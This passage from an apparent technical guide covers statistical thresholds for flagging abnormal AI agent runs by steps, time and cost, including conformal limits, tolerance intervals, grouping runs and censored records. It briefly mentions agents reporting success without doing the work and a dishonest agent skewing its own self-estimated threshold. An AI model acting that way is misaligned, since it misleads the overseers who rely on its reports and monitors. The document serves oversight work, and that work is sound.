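The extra confidence raises the threshold. On average, only 1 in 60 sound runs exceeds the largest of 59 past values, so the typical false alarm rate is well below the 5% the team was prepared to accept. With a spread of 1.34, the true 95th percentile is only 1.62 times the median, but the largest of 59 values is typically 1.94 times the median, so a bad run that costs 1.8 times the median would usually go undetected.

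Teams with more records can use a value below the maximum, which Blatman and colleagues recommend to reduce the noise. For the same 95% coverage and 95% confidence, the second-largest value requires at least 93 runs and the third-largest at least 124. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (Pourmohamad, Richardson and Sansó, 2026) describes a different method, which estimates the quantile with a Bayesian procedure and tunes it on resampled versions of the data until it reaches the desired confidence. In the paper's simulations, this method often gave tighter limits than the classical methods while keeping the coverage. But resampling can't add information about runs more extreme than any in the records, so the method can't make up for a lack of data in the far tail.

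Wilks's formula applies to a threshold chosen in advance. If a team tries several thresholds on its records and keeps the one that looks best, the stated confidence no longer holds. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives a stricter bound on the false alarm rate that holds for all thresholds at once.

### The far tail

A more extreme threshold depends on fewer of the past runs. With 99 runs, a 1% threshold depends only on the largest value. If costs are log-normal with a spread of 1.34, that value lies between 1.7 and 2.6 times the median in 90% of cases. With a spread of 3, the range is 8 to 37 times the median, so wide that the threshold is hardly usable.

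A simulation in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013), a paper on nuclear safety, shows the same instability. The largest value in a first sample of 59 was about 45, and 234 of 1,000 further samples of 59 had a larger maximum. Before either sample is drawn, the chance that the second will have the higher maximum is one half. A team that recalculates its threshold every two months from fresh records can expect it to fluctuate even if the agent hasn't changed.

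Extreme value theory offers a way to go further out than the records allow. In many distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high level follow roughly the same family of curves, the generalized Pareto distributions, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, turned this result into a threshold rule:

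1. Take about 1,000 past values and set a starting level t at their 98% quantile.
2. For each value above t, record the excess over t.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto curve to the excesses, which gives a scale a and a shape c. A larger c means a heavier tail.
4. For a desired false alarm rate q, with n past values of which N lie above t, set the threshold at t + (a/c) × ((qn/N)^(−c) − 1).

Suppose 20 of 1,000 past runs cost more than $2.00, and the fit gives a = $0.40 and c = 0.2. For a false alarm rate of 0.1%, qn/N is 0.05 and the threshold is 2 + 2 × (0.05^(−0.2) − 1) = $3.64. The formula also works for rates below 1/(n + 1), where the conformal rule can't give a threshold.

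However, the result depends on the shape c, which is hard to estimate from 20 excesses. The standard error of c is roughly (1 + c)/√N, or 0.27 in this example. The threshold would be $3.20 with c close to 0 and $4.78 with c = 0.5. Both values of c are compatible with the data, so the $3.64 threshold is not precise to the cent.

Siffer and colleagues assume that the values are independent and that their distribution has one peak and doesn't change. A second version of the method subtracts a moving average to handle changing data. They tested the thresholds on 15,000 values of normally distributed noise with q = 0.1%, and the error was small and fell with more values. Agent costs have a much thicker tail than a normal distribution, so this was a fairly easy test. Applying the method to the logarithms of costs would make the data more like the test data.

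Few teams have 1,000 similar runs, since a nightly job would take almost three years to produce them. With fewer than 19 runs, only a rule that assumes the shape of the distribution can give a 5% threshold, and the log-normal version is the most reasonable choice. With 19 or more, the conformal threshold can be computed at 5%, and it becomes fairly dependable from about 100. For false-alarm rates well below 1%, most people have too little data to set a threshold without assuming something about the tail.

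### Several measures and many runs

A monitor that checks steps, time and cost gives every sound run three chances to cause a false alarm. With a 5% threshold on each and no correlation between them, the combined rate is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

If step count, time and cost always rose and fell together, the same runs would exceed all three thresholds and the combined rate would stay at 5%. The combined rate can't exceed 15%, the sum of the three individual rates, however the measures are correlated.

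Steps and cost are closely related. Smékal reports a correlation of 0.953 between their logarithms across 2,390 successful runs. If both logarithms are normally distributed and each threshold has a 5% false alarm rate, the combined rate is 6.3%, compared with 9.8% if the two measures were uncorrelated. If each threshold has a 1% rate, the combined rate is 1.3%.

The correlation within a group of similar runs may well be lower, because Smékal's figure pools five tasks and three effort settings. The cheapest task had medians of 12 steps and $0.11, and the most expensive had 38 steps and $1.16, so differences between tasks contribute a lot to the pooled correlation. At a correlation of 0.7, the combined rate for two 5% thresholds would be 8.0%. Elapsed time probably correlates less with steps or cost, since it includes slow servers and waiting for people. If it were unrelated to both, adding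 it would bring the combined rate at Smékal's correlation to about 11%.

The simplest correction is to divide α by the number of measures. For a combined false-alarm rate of at most 5%, each of three measures gets 1.67%, and the conformal rule needs 59 past runs instead of 19. This is somewhat too strict when the measures are correlated.

A single combined score avoids the need for the extra data. For example, the monitor can divide each run's steps, time and cost by their usual values, take the largest of the three ratios and compute one conformal threshold for it. As Hennhöfer and colleagues explain, the guarantee holds for any score, provided that the usual values and the threshold are computed from different runs. With a poor score, the monitor would miss more bad runs but wouldn't raise extra false alarms.

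Tolerance limits also need more runs when they cover several measures. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* notes that Wilks's formula takes a different form for two or more limited quantities. Each additional measure uses up one more extreme value, so limits on two measures need as many runs as a limit set at the second-largest value of a single measure, and limits on three need as many as one set at the third-largest. The largest step count and the largest cost among 93 runs together cover 95% of future runs with 95% confidence. Adding time as a third measure raises the requirement to 124 runs.

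False alarms also add up over many runs, even with a well-chosen threshold. With α = 1%, a team with 3,000 sound runs a month will get about 30 of them. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged runs. It sorts the p-values of a batch of m runs and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k/m times the accepted share. It then flags the runs with the k smallest p-values.

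Limiting the share of flags that are false can require many past runs. If one run in a batch of 100 is bad and the accepted share of false flags is 10%, the bad run needs a p-value of 0.001 or less to be flagged, which takes at least 999 past runs. If ten are bad, p-values of 0.01 are low enough, and 99 past runs can suffice. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on space shuttle data, with 1,000 reference values and an accepted share of 20%. It found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its flags were false.

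All these p-values depend on the same past runs, so their errors are related. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates this with two different sets of reference data. If the past runs happened to be unusually cheap, the threshold is too low for every later run until somebody recalculates it. A team that gets 10% false alarms in the first month from a 5% threshold shouldn't expect a rate below 5% in the second month to balance it out.

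### Runs that end too soon

An unusually short run can also indicate a problem. The agent may have given up, lost access to a tool or reported success without doing the work. The monitor checks a run against a minimum threshold only after it stops, because until then it could still get longer.

The conformal rule can also set a lower threshold. The monitor multiplies n + 1 by α, rounds down to a whole number k and flags a run that falls below the k-th smallest past value. Again, 19 runs are enough for 5%. To keep the combined rate at 5% when checking both ends, a monitor can allow 2.5% at each, which takes 39 runs. For a two-sided tolerance limit, *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* gives the example of 100 runs, where the range from the lowest to the highest value covers 95.3% of future runs with 95% confidence. Extreme value methods can set lower thresholds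 too.

Rules based on the mean and standard deviation of raw costs rarely flag unusually cheap runs. With a spread of 1.34, the mean minus 2σ is 0.42 times the median, and only about 0.15% of sound runs cost less than that, compared with 2.3% for a normal distribution. With a spread of 3, even the mean minus 1σ is negative, as is Tukey's lower fence, so neither rule could ever flag a cheap run. On the logarithmic scale, the lower threshold is the geometric mean divided by the geometric standard deviation to the power k. For a job that usually takes 20 steps with a spread of 1.34, k = 2 gives 20 / 1.34² = 11.1, so the monitor would flag runs of 11 steps or fewer.

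A lower threshold on step count is useful only for jobs that normally take many steps. If more than 5% of sound runs finish in one step, a threshold set at the 5th percentile is one step, and no run can fall below it. This would happen with the agent that settled 99% of its security findings in one step. Token counts or cost may still distinguish a proper one-step answer from an empty one.

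## How should runs of different kinds of task be grouped or adjusted?

Suppose a company uses one agent for two jobs. Password resets make up 90% of its runs and take a median of 10 steps, while code migrations make up 10% and take a median of 100. If a monitor pools all the runs, their 95th percentile is about 100 steps, because the longest 5% of runs are the longer half of the migrations. A threshold at that value gives the intended overall false alarm rate of 5%, but it flags half of the normal migrations and none of the resets. It would miss a reset that takes 90 steps, nine times the median.

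A pooled lower threshold has the same problem. If resets have a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, the pooled 5th percentile is about 6 steps, so a migration abandoned after 12 steps isn't flagged. Pooled thresholds also depend on the mix of jobs. If migrations fall from 10% of runs to 4%, the 95th percentile drops from 100 steps to about 20, even though neither kind of job has changed.

Taking logarithms doesn't help here, because the pooled data still have two peaks. Suppose migrations vary more than resets do, with a spread of 2. The geometric mean of the pool is then 12.6 steps, and a threshold two standard deviations above it on the logarithmic scale is 59 steps. That threshold flags about three quarters of the migrations.

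### Groups that are too small

One remedy is to compare each run only with past runs of the same kind, its *comparison group*, but every division leaves fewer runs per group. Ten task types, three models, two harnesses and three effort settings make 180 combinations. A team with 3,000 runs a month would average fewer than 17 per group, short of the 19 that the conformal rule requires for a 5% threshold. In the example of the resets and migrations, the company needs about 190 runs in total to collect 19 migrations, and about 990 to collect the 99 required for a 1% threshold.

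A program that uses the largest past value as the alarm threshold whenever a group is too small will cause many false alarms. With only four past runs, a new normal run has a one in five chance of exceeding the largest.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports both problems in predictions of how Alzheimer's disease will progress. Separate ranges for each subgroup of patients covered too few outcomes when a subgroup was small, and a single range for all patients covered too few when a subgroup had more extreme outcomes than the rest. The paper's method keeps separate ranges but adds some pooling across subgroups.

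### The reference class problem

Choosing which past runs to compare a run with is an example of what philosophers call the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and its apparent probability depends on which one is used. An insurer could class the same man by his age, his job or his illness, and each would give a different chance of his surviving the next ten years. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. His advice is sensible for agent runs too, but it doesn't always pick out a single class. For a Rust task from a particular engineer, the monitor could use everyone's Rust runs or all of that engineer's runs, and neither group contains the other.

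The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people making forecasts rely too much on the details of the case in front of them and neglect how similar cases turned out. In 1979 they proposed choosing a class of similar cases, looking at the distribution of its outcomes, and moving the estimate towards the class average, with a larger move if the case is hard to predict. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed this into *reference class forecasting*. British transport guidance from 2004, based on his work, raised road budgets by 32% and rail budgets by 57% to keep the risk of an overrun to one in five.

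These increases are ratios to an estimate, and such ratios are also a good way to compare agent runs of different sizes. Records are much easier to collect for agents than for railways, since a team can collect hundreds of finished runs in a month.

### Which differences deserve their own group

A difference between runs matters if it changes the usual cost by much more than the cost varies between repeats of the same task. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,712 runs from six models on four kinds of task, each in two harnesses. The table gives medians for GPT-5.4 in one harness.

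| Kind of task | Model calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 4 | 21,600 |
| Questions that need a Wikipedia search | 8 | 38,100 |
| Bug fixes | 21 | 245,400 |
| Questions about long documents | 6 | 762,500 |

The right groups depend on the measure. Questions about long documents take few calls but use the most tokens. Grouping them with exam questions would give a usable baseline for steps but not for tokens, because the two tasks' median token counts differ by a factor of 35.

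Runs need to be grouped by model and harness together. On bug fixes, Qwen3.8-27B used a median of 526,000 tokens in DeepSeek's harness and 211,500 in another harness, OpenHands, while Claude Opus 4.6 used 258,100 in DeepSeek's and 470,700 in OpenHands. Detailed data from a different harness can be less useful than a simple median from the right one. Ouyang and colleagues trained a predictor on runs from DeepSeek's harness and tested it on OpenHands runs. Its predictions before a run started had an error 4% larger than using the median of OpenHands runs would have given. A predictor trained on OpenHands runs had an error 17% smaller than using that median.

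### A separate threshold for each group

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes Mondrian conformal prediction, which assigns every case to exactly one group. The method applies the conformal rule separately within each group, comparing a new case only with past cases in its own group.

If the runs within a group are exchangeable, the false alarm rate in that group is at most α. An overall guarantee is much weaker, because a rate of 5% can be 0% in one group and 50% in another, as with the resets and migrations. Measuring each run as a ratio to its group's median isn't enough to fix this if the groups have different spreads:

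| Threshold | Resets flagged | Migrations flagged | All runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps for every run | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| 1.72 times the group's median | 3% | 22% | 5% |
| 16 steps for resets, 313 for migrations | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The table assumes log-normal step counts with spreads of 1.34 and 2, and enough runs to know both distributions.

The groups don't all need the same false-alarm rate. A team with 2,700 resets a month gets 135 false alarms from them at 5%, but only 27 at 1%, and it has plenty of data to set the stricter threshold. It could keep 5% for the 300 migrations, which would add 15 false alarms.

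*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) points out that the conformal rule's correction for sample size is largest in the smallest groups. With 38 past runs, the 5% threshold is the largest value, which only 2.6% of sound runs exceed on average. With 39, it is the second-largest value, which 5% of sound runs exceed on average. The threshold can therefore fall noticeably when a group gets its 39th run, even if that run was ordinary.

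*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) points out that no method can guarantee the rate for every individual kind of run without assumptions about the distribution. A team therefore has to choose the groups beforehand. Mondrian groups also can't overlap. A team that wants a 5% rate for two overlapping groups, such as all Rust runs and all runs by new employees, can instead use quantile regression with a term for membership of each group. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) develops a version of this with stronger guarantees for finite samples.

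### Partial pooling

A new group with five runs has some information of its own, but not enough for a threshold. *Partial pooling* combines the group's average with the average of all groups and relies more on the group as its runs accumulate. It works like this:

1. Take the logarithm of each run's cost. Compute the group's own mean and the mean across groups.
2. Estimate σ, the standard deviation of log costs within a group, and τ, the standard deviation of the true means between groups.
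3. Give the group's own mean the weight n/(n + σ²/τ²), and give the rest of the weight to the mean across groups.
4. Convert the weighted mean back into dollars.

The weight follows from how uncertain each average is. A mean of n runs has a variance of σ²/n, and the mean across groups, used as a guess for one group, has a variance of τ². Weighting each by the reciprocal of its variance gives the group's own mean a share of

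(n/σ²) / (n/σ² + 1/τ²) = n/(n + σ²/τ²).

Suppose the typical group has a geometric mean of $0.50, costs within a group have a spread of 2, and the group means have a spread of 1.5. Then σ is 0.693, τ is 0.405 and σ²/τ² is 2.92. The table shows a group whose own runs average $1.00. The last column gives a threshold for a 5% false alarm rate that also allows for the remaining uncertainty about the group's mean.

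| Runs in the group | Weight on its own mean | Estimated mean | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0.50 | $1.87 |
| 1 | 0.25 | $0.60 | $2.14 |
| 5 | 0.63 | $0.77 | $2.60 |
| 20 | 0.87 | $0.92 | $2.93 |
| 100 | 0.97 | $0.98 | $3.08 |

Even a group with no runs gets a threshold, which is a major advantage. However, unusually expensive groups get too many alarms at first. If this group's true mean is $1.00, the correct threshold is $3.13, and the threshold computed after a single run flags about 14% of sound runs. Unusually cheap groups get thresholds that are too high at first, so bad runs in them are easier to miss.

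This version also assumes that every group has the same spread, so it has the problem shown by the 1.72 ratio in the earlier table. Estimating τ also requires many groups, even when each group has many runs. Smékal used the same kind of model to estimate how parts of a task description affect cost, and noted that five tasks give little information about the variation between tasks. The estimates therefore depended partly on a prior assumption about the size of that variation.

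Ouyang and colleagues have some evidence that data from other models helps after a model change. They held out one model at a time and trained a predictor on the others. When 3 to 10 tasks from the held-out model were available, combining them with the other models' data gave smaller errors than using them alone. The predictor estimated the cost of the next model call, so the result may not apply to whole runs.

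### Expected cost from a regression

A team can estimate how each feature changes the cost and combine the effects, instead of dividing runs into ever smaller groups. For example, a regression on log costs might give an expected cost of $0.20 for a Python bug fix at low effort, with multipliers of 4.8 for maximum effort and 1.5 for OCaml. The expected cost of an OCaml bug fix at maximum effort would then be $1.44. The monitor compares runs by the ratio of actual to expected cost. If that OCaml run actually cost $3.60, its ratio would be 2.5, and the monitor would flag it if 95% of sound past runs had ratios below 2.2.

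With the ten task types, three models, two harnesses and three effort settings from before, the regression has 15 coefficients, while separate groups need 180 thresholds. But the regression assumes that each factor has the same effect regardless of the others. Since the effect of the harness depends on the model, it would need extra terms for combinations of the two.

*Quantile regression* estimates the threshold directly by fitting the 95th percentile rather than the average. It penalises errors unequally. Each dollar by which a run exceeds the fitted value adds 0.95 to the penalty, and each dollar by which it falls short adds 0.05. Raising the fitted value slightly therefore cuts the penalty by 0.95 per dollar for every run above it and adds 0.05 per dollar for every run below it, and these changes balance when 5% of runs are above. Unlike a single ratio, this method lets the spread of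 costs vary with each feature, but it needs a fair number of expensive runs for every feature.

Decision trees can do something similar without anyone specifying a formula. *Chimera* (2026), a system that schedules the work of several agents, uses a quantile random forest to predict how much output a workflow will still produce. The forest combines many trees that sort past cases by features such as the stage of the workflow and the name of the model. Chimera uses the median of the predicted distribution, but a monitor could take the 95th percentile from the same forest.

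Ouyang and colleagues' predictor estimates a run's token use before it starts, based on the wording of the task and other features. For GPT-5.4 on bug fixes, its average error was 144,000 tokens, or 30% of the average run's total. That was 20% less than the 179,000-token error from using the median of past runs by the same model on the same benchmark. In repeated runs of selected tasks, the predictor's 90% ranges contained only 82% of the totals. A team that uses such ranges as thresholds should check the actual false alarm rate on runs that it didn't use for fitting. It can also apply the conformal rule to the ratios from those runs, which corrects the overall false alarm rate but not the rate in each group.

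Before starting a task, an agent can also estimate how many tokens it will use. Bai and colleagues let coding agents inspect the project and run preliminary commands before estimating, but all the models they tested had difficulty predicting their usage. In Ouyang and colleagues' comparison, such estimates were off by 152,000 tokens, which was nearly as accurate as the trained predictor. These estimates require no past runs, but the inspection itself uses tokens. If a monitor relies on them, a confused or dishonest agent can influence its own threshold.

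### One trial run

A short trial turned out to be much more informative than anything known beforehand. Smékal tested this on the five bug-fixing tasks, leaving out one task at a time:

1. From the other four tasks, learn how expensive each combination of task description and effort setting is relative to the task's average.
2. Run the new task once, with the full description at low effort, for about $0.11.
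3. Divide the cost of that run by the relative cost of its combination, which gives the new task's general cost level.
4. Multiply this level by the relative cost of any other combination to predict what it will cost.

Without a trial run, the median error was 161%. One trial run reduced it to 36%, and ten reduced it only to 25%. With one trial run, a budget of 1.9 times the prediction was enough for 90% of the settings.

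Partial pooling explains why a single run was so informative. The median costs of the five tasks have a spread of about 2.6, compared with 1.34 between repeats, so the formula gives a single run a weight of about 0.92. More runs can reduce the effect of chance, but they can't correct for differences in how tasks respond to effort or wording, which Smékal's method leaves out.

The 1.9 comes from five tasks and one model, so it could easily be different elsewhere. It also applies to the average cost of each setting, and single runs vary around that average. If the prediction error and this variation are both log-normal, a budget that covers 90% of individual runs would be about 2.1 times the prediction.

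For a one-off task, a trial run may be pointless because the trial itself will often complete the task. Runs of these five tasks succeeded between 86% and nearly 100% of the time. The method makes more sense for recurring jobs, where the first finished run serves as the trial and no extra run is needed.

### The nearest past tasks

A monitor can also build a new comparison group for each run from the past runs with the most similar tasks. Software turns each task description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then measures the angle between the new task's embedding and each past one, and selects the runs with the smallest angles. If it selects 50 runs, the conformal 5% threshold would be the second-largest cost among them.

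*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) embeds the instruction together with the beginning of the agent's first observation, which helps separate tasks that have the same wording but different starting points. For example, "Update the dependencies" could be easy in one project but take all day in another.

Searching past cases is fast enough to do before every run. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports 0.2 milliseconds to score 11,999 past cases and pick the top 50, plus about 570 milliseconds to compute the new embedding. Both papers use retrieval for other purposes, one to give agents useful memories and the other to estimate confidence in answers. Neither result shows whether similar descriptions imply similar costs.

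Ten closely matched past runs are too few to estimate what the most expensive 5% cost, and 200 will include unrelated tasks. The conformal guarantee also no longer strictly holds if the monitor chooses reference runs for their similarity to the new one. It is better to estimate the new run's expected cost from the median of its close matches, and to set the threshold from the ratios of actual to expected cost in many other runs.

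### Recent runs by the same user

Schedulers on computing clusters relied on users' estimates of how long their jobs would take and stopped any job that exceeded its estimate, so users tended to ask for far too much time. *Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather Than User Runtime Estimates* (Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson, 2007) replaced these estimates with the average running time of the same user's last two finished jobs. In simulations based on the records of four supercomputers, this average was 60% to 62% accurate, compared with 31% to 47% for the users' own estimates, where accuracy is the shorter of the predicted and actual times divided by the longer.

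Tsafrir and colleagues also tried 8,640 variants of the method on each set of records. The most reliable variants used only the last one or two jobs, whatever their kind, and those that searched further back for similar jobs usually did worse. This is an argument against elaborate grouping. But the study judged the variants by how well the scheduler performed, and counted jobs as similar only if the user had requested the same amount of time. A monitor with good task labels might benefit more from grouping similar runs.

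Two past jobs can give a rough estimate of typical runtime, but not of how long the slowest jobs will take. In an earlier study that Tsafrir and colleagues cite, the predicted runtime was the mean of similar past jobs plus 1.5 standard deviations, and about 20% of jobs still ran longer. If runtimes were normally distributed, 7% would.

A monitor can take its baseline from a user's recent runs and its threshold from many runs. It divides each run's cost by the geometric mean cost of the user's previous two runs on the same project, then applies the conformal rule to these ratios across all users. With a spread of 1.34, the noise from averaging two runs raises the 5% threshold only from 1.62 to 1.80 times the usual cost. However, if a user's last two runs both got stuck in loops, the baseline will be so high that a third such run looks normal.

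### Features known only after the run

All these methods should use only features that were fixed before the agent started, such as the instruction, the state of the project, the model and the effort setting. Features that depend on what the agent did can hide the problem the monitor is meant to detect. For example, if an agent gets stuck on a password reset and makes 300 tool calls, the run's cost looks normal when compared only with other runs that made 300 tool calls.

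The same mistake can be harder to see in a regression. In Smékal's data, the number of steps alone accounts for about 91% of the variance in log cost, so a model that includes step count will fit past costs well. But it will also predict a high cost for any run with many steps, so a looping run will have a ratio of actual to predicted cost close to 1.

A program that assigns task labels by reading the whole transcript may group a reset with the migrations if the agent strayed from its task and started rewriting code. Grouping or adjusting runs by the number of files changed, the number of sub-agents or the final outcome carries the same risk. A useful check is to ask whether the feature would have had the same value if the run had gone wrong.

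Comparing runs with the same number of steps is still a useful separate check because it can reveal faults other than loops, such as a lost cache.

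## What goes wrong when the record of past runs is incomplete, contaminated or out of date?

The thresholds described so far assume that every recorded run went well, finished on its own and took place under current conditions. Real records usually also include runs that a limit cut short, runs that went wrong unnoticed, and runs by a model the team has since replaced. All of these shift the threshold, and some of the resulting errors grow each time the team recalculates it.

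### Runs that a limit cut short

Suppose a harness stops any run that reaches 50 steps, and 10% of runs do. Statisticians call these runs *censored*, because the record gives only a lower bound on how many steps they would have taken.

Dropping censored runs makes every quantile too low. If the longest 10% of runs are censored, the 95th percentile of the remaining runs is only the 85.5th percentile of all runs (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855). For example, if step counts are log-normal with a geometric standard deviation of 2 and a true 95th percentile of 64 steps, the 95th percentile of the completed runs is 43 steps. A threshold of 43 flags 14.5% of all runs instead of 5%.

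Counting the censored runs as 50-step runs causes the opposite problem. The top 10% of the values are then all 50, so the 95th percentile is also 50. No run can take more than 50 steps, so the monitor never flags anything. Quantiles below the 90th percentile are still correct.

Researchers who predict the running times of algorithms have the same problem, because they often stop slow runs to save computing time. In the experiments in *Efficient Benchmarking of Algorithm Configuration Procedures via Model-Based Surrogates* (2017), this affected between 11% and 38% of runs. *SATzilla* (2011), which describes a program that picks the fastest solver for a logic problem, reports that both shortcuts predicted running times significantly worse than a method that estimates how long the stopped runs would have taken:

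1. Fit a model of running times as if the stopped runs had finished at the cutoff.
2. Use the model to estimate each stopped run's full length, given that it exceeded the cutoff.
3. Refit the model with these estimates, and repeat until they settle.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times, needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If nᵢ runs are still going at step i and dᵢ of them finish at that step, the estimated share of runs that need more than t steps is the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all steps up to t. A run that was stopped before it finished counts toward nᵢ until the step where it stopped, and not after.

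If every run has the same 50-step limit, this adds nothing to a simple count. The curve falls to 10% at step 50 and ends there because no run was observed past the limit, so the 95th percentile could be 51 steps or 5,000.

The estimator is more useful when runs stop at different points. In *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026), each agent run had an hour, a million tokens and 200 messages, so a slow run could end at almost any step. Here is an invented example with 100 runs:

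| Steps | Still running at the start | Finished | Estimated share that needs more steps | Stopped at the end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 100 | 40 | 0.60 | 10 |
| 21–40 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 × 20/50 = 0.24 | 5 |
| 41–50 | 15 | 5 | 0.24 × 10/15 = 0.16 | 10 |

An estimated 76% of runs need 40 steps or fewer. Dropping the stopped runs would give 93%, and counting them as finished would give 85%.

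*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applied the method to agents with a cutoff at step 20. It also reports the *restricted mean*, the average number of steps up to the cutoff. Counting a run that reached the cutoff as 20 steps is correct for this measure, so the restricted mean is convenient for comparing two sets of runs under the same limit.

Estimating step counts beyond the limit requires either an assumption or more data. *Bayes DistNet* (2020) explains how to fit a chosen curve to censored running times. A finished run contributes the curve's density at its running time to the likelihood, and a stopped run contributes the probability of exceeding the cutoff. Fitting a log-normal curve this way would recover the 64 steps in the first example, but nothing in the records could confirm the curve's shape above 50 steps.

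A team can also exempt a random sample of runs from the limit. With 3,000 runs a month, exempting one in ten would give about 30 runs a month that pass 50 steps, which is enough to roughly estimate the 95th percentile. The exempt runs still need a limit, though a much higher one, to contain the cost of a runaway run.

### When the reason for stopping matters

Kaplan–Meier assumes that stopped runs would have continued like the others still going at that step. This holds when runs are stopped by a fixed step limit, but not when people stop runs that look stuck.

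Suppose 40 of 100 runs are still going at step 30. Users stop ten of them, all of which would have taken more than 60 steps, and 5 of the other 30 also take more than 60. The true share above 60 steps is 15%, but the estimator gives 0.40 × 5/30 = 6.7%. This error can't be detected from the records, but the true share can be bounded. It is 5% if none of the ten would have passed 60 steps, and 15% if all of them would have.

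Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives reasons for 500,000 interruptions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In 17% of them, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. A baseline that leaves out the further steps, time and cost those runs would have used is too low. In another 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone, and those runs may have been nearly finished. Claude classified the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

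Time limits can bias step counts too. If a slow test suite makes each step take longer and makes the task harder, the runs that hit the time limit are the ones that would have needed the most steps. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), which tests ways of shortening an agent's context, found that whether runs hit the time limit or the step limit depended on the model and the method. With some methods, GLM often ran out of time, while Devstral often ran out of steps. A baseline without the time-limited runs would underestimate GLM's step counts more than Devstral's.

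### The shrinking limit

Censoring gets worse if the monitor's own threshold stops the runs. Suppose a team stops runs at the 95th percentile and regularly recalculates that percentile from the runs completed since the threshold last changed. Let F(x) be the share of runs that would finish within x steps if nothing stopped them.

1. The first limit, L₀, satisfies F(L₀) = 0.95.
2. Every completed run is now below L₀, so the share of completed runs within x steps is F(x)/0.95.
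3. The new limit L₁ is the 95th percentile of those, so F(L₁)/0.95 = 0.95 and F(L₁) = 0.95².
4. Each recalculation multiplies by 0.95 again, so after k of them F(L_k) = 0.95^(k+1).

For a job with a median of 20 steps and a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, this gives:

| Recalculations | Quantile of the original distribution | Limit in steps | Runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 32.4 | 5% |
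| 1 | 0.903 | 29.2 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.857 | 27.3 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.735 | 24.0 | 26% |
| 12 | 0.513 | 20.2 | 49% |

After five recalculations, the limit has fallen to about the 73rd percentile. After a year, a team that recalculates monthly would be stopping half of its runs, even though the agent hasn't changed. Keeping all the old completed runs slows this decline but doesn't stop it. If the team also keeps an equally large batch of runs from before the first limit was set, the limit is at the 88th percentile after five recalculations.

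The same thing happens if no runs are stopped but a program automatically removes flagged runs from the baseline, because this also cuts off the top 5% each time.

*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyzes a version of this problem at airlines. An airline reserves seats for expensive tickets based on how many it sold before, ignoring the fact that selling more cheap tickets reduces those sales. Lower sales reduce its next estimate, so it reserves even fewer seats. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) shows stock levels falling in the same way when a shop treats sales as demand, even though it can't sell more than it has. The paper calls the example unrealistic because any inventory manager would step in, but a script that recalculates an agent's limit overnight may have nobody checking its results.

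Counting the stopped runs prevents the systematic decline, because if 5% of runs reach the limit, the 95th percentile of all runs is still the limit. But random variation between batches can only lower the estimate. It drops when fewer than 5% of a batch reach the limit, but when more than 5% do, the records don't show how far it should rise, because those runs were stopped at the limit. Older records from when the limit was higher help, as do runs that were exempted from it.

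*Adaptive Data-Driven Inventory Control with Censored Demand Based on Kaplan-Meier Estimator* (Levi and colleagues, 2011) uses Kaplan–Meier to set stock levels from censored sales. According to *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026), most work on the problem lets the decision maker vary the stock to learn about demand, and it isn't clear which policy to use when only old censored records are available. That is a good reason to start exempting some runs from the limit before it has been in place for months.

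### Past runaways in the baseline

Bad runs in the records can hide new ones. Take a job with a median cost of $0.50 and a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, and suppose 2 of its 100 recorded runs got stuck and cost $10 each. The table shows how each threshold changes:

| Rule | 100 sound runs | 98 sound runs and two at $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean + 3σ | $0.99 | $4.72 |
| Mean + 3σ of the logarithms | $1.20 | $2.45 |
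| Median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD of the logarithms | $1.20 | $1.24 |
| Conformal threshold, 5% | about $0.81 | about $0.87 |
| Conformal threshold, 1% | about $1 | $10 |

With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, a new run could cost nine times the median without being flagged. The two bad runs raise the mean only from $0.52 to $0.71, but they raise the standard deviation from $0.16 to $1.34. Taking logarithms of the costs reduces this distortion, and using the median and MAD of those logarithms nearly eliminates it.

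A threshold set by ranking past runs can tolerate some bad runs, but fewer when the target false alarm rate is lower. Among 100 past runs, two bad ones have little effect on the 5% threshold, but a single one can raise the 1% threshold to any level. A team that wants a very low false alarm rate therefore has to check its most expensive past runs individually.

### Only successful runs, or all runs?

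Teams can build the baseline from successful runs alone or from all runs, and the choice can change the threshold a lot. Suppose 20% of runs fail, the median failed run costs twice as much as the median successful one, and costs in both groups are lognormally distributed with a geometric standard deviation of 1.34. A threshold at the 95th percentile would then be 1.62 times the median cost of a successful run if the baseline includes only successful runs, and 2.45 times that median if it includes all runs.

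| Baseline | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged | All runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 5% | 77% | 19% |
| All runs | 0.1% | 24% | 5% |

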